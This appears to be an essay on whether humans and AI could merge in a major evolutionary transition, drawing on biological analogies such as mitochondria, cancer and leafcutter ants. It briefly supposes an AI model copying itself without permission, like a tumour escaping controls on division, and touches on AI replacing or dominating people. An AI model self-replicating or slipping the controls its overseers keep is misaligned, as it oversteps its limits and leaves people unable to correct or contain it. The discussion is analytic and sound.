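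Like a virus, the tumour has reproductive autonomy but little organismal autonomy, and an AI model that copied itself without permission would be similar. But a cancer cell inherits the machinery for dividing and only has to escape the controls on division, whereas an AI model has no copying machinery of its own. People can therefore try to withhold what it needs to copy itself.

An escape can also lead to a merger. In experiments with bacteria, Rainey and his colleagues showed that mutant cells which exploited simple groups could, under the right conditions, start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. So a lineage that begins by exploiting a group may become the group's means of reproduction.

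### Slow births and fast updates

Selection that acts on pairs of people and AI through their children can work only as fast as humans reproduce. If a human generation lasts 25 years, a company that releases four models a year will release 100 in one generation. The bacterial variant with a 10 per cent advantage needed about 48 generations to spread from 1 per cent of its population to half. The same spread would take about 1,200 years for pairs of people and AI, even with perfect inheritance. If the favoured pairs had twice as many children as the rest, it would still take more than 160 years.

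A major transition can occur despite a difference in speed. Bacteria in Rainey's mats divide many times before a mat leaves offspring, and mitochondria divide many times within one human life. But in the experiment, the researchers discarded half the communities every two days, often enough to hold back the faster strain. Nothing comparable eliminates pairs of people and AI, so developers' choices would influence the AI far more than family inheritance would.

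Updates would also erase what families passed on. If each update preserved 99 per cent of what made one family's AI different from another's, only about 37 per cent of the difference would remain after 100 updates. If each preserved 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would remain. A family could keep its AI's memories and settings in a separate file that updates left alone. Selection could then act on that file, but only to the extent that the file affected how many children people had. An AI that helped its users earn more but led them to have fewer children would become rarer through this kind of selection, however much customers liked it.

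Companies vary and compete, but they rarely leave offspring in the evolutionary sense, because training new staff and passing on an organisation's methods takes a lot of work. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt suggests that AI agents could remove this obstacle by learning how a business works. The owners could then copy the agents to start another business and hire people for the remaining jobs. Companies could reproduce this way much faster than families do. Rainey discusses a similar possibility and expects such companies to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines.

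Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary, but the idea avoids the problem of slow human births. It is less clear that the employees would be part of the new individual. They would join as adults and could resign, and their children wouldn't belong to the daughter company. Some ants raid other species' nests for young, which grow up to work for the raiders. These workers help the raiders' colony reproduce and evolve, but none of the colony's next generation descends from them. A self-copying company could use people in a similar way, and they might lose a good deal of freedom at work without humans and AI merging.

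### Is dependence enough?

People already depend on many things that aren't part of them. Most of us would go hungry without wheat, rice or maize, and modern maize can't spread its seeds without farmers. But farmers and maize reproduce separately, and a farmer's daughter can grow a different crop. Leafcutter ants have a closer partnership with the fungus they eat. A young queen takes a piece of it from her mother's nest to start her own garden, so colony and fungus pass to the next generation together. Rainey's rule about copying devices would link people and AI across generations in the same way.

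Replying to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) asks in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* when a person and an AI would form a single thinking system, which is a separate question from whether they evolve as one. Shi describes five levels of integration. The lowest is using a tool whose removal wouldn't change a person's habits of thought. The next three are AI that organises information for a person, stable routines in which each side responds to the other, and a shared history that affects what both do next. At the highest level, person and AI would jointly maintain and revise memories of events and use them for many purposes. Shi considers this level "not established". Frequent use isn't enough to reach it, since a driver may be lost without a navigation system even though the system remains entirely external.

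Joint inheritance may not be enough either. Children usually learn their parents' language, depend on it for much of their thinking, and pass it on, much as they might with an inherited AI. Yet Rainey lists language among the human products that have not created new evolutionary individuals. He could explain this by saying that neighbouring families mostly speak the same language, which leaves little difference between them for selection to act on. The same is true of families who use the same company's model. Rainey also says that AI differs from older tools such as hammers because it can learn from its user and respond at once. This would make dependence grow faster, but it wouldn't by itself create the lasting differences between families that selection requires.

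The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks doubts that a major transition is under way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see resemblances between AI and past transitions, since AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods change how they process information, and agents work in teams. In an article that Open Forum republished, Brooks replies that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. The Hugging Face attack supports his caution, because hundreds of agents worked together but their group left no descendant groups for selection to act on.

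Brooks accepts that a new kind of individual made of people and machines would definitely qualify as a major transition. He would also count the appearance of a whole new realm of intelligent life. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry fears a transition in which evolvable AI replaces people or at least dominates them. Replacement would be the opposite of a merger, so evidence that people and AI are growing together doesn't support that fear, even though both outcomes are called "major transitions".

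### Where the autonomy would go

If humans and machines did merge, the trend toward greater autonomy could continue without producing an independent machine. A company might run for months with little attention from any one person, while its staff followed routines set by AI and each AI system worked within narrow limits. The company would have gained operational autonomy, but none of its machines could survive or reproduce alone. This would be true even if AI coordinated the work, just as a cell's nucleus controls much of what the cell does but, like a mitochondrion, can't live outside it.

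McShea's argument even gives a reason to expect less autonomous machines. If independent parts endanger the whole, companies that confine each AI system to a narrow job should do better than those whose agents pursue their own projects. This holds only if the likely damage outweighs what the extra freedom earns, and if the company itself bears that damage.

People could also be the parts that lose autonomy. Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that started a transition will be in control, and that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost autonomy but the result was more complex and stable organisation. However, the stability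 of the whole is little comfort to people, because they care about running their own lives and mitochondria, as far as anyone knows, don't care about anything.

People can also recover what they give up, at least for now. Mitochondria inherited their ancestors' gene losses, but children whose parents rely on AI to find their way or manage their money are still born able to learn both, provided somebody can teach them. McShea speculates that life in complex societies may have made people less flexible, but also that abilities they no longer need for survival may have become available for science and art. Handing more decisions to AI could reduce human autonomy long before any evolutionary merger, but the loss would be cultural rather than genetic, and people could reverse it as long as they kept the skills and the legal power to do so.
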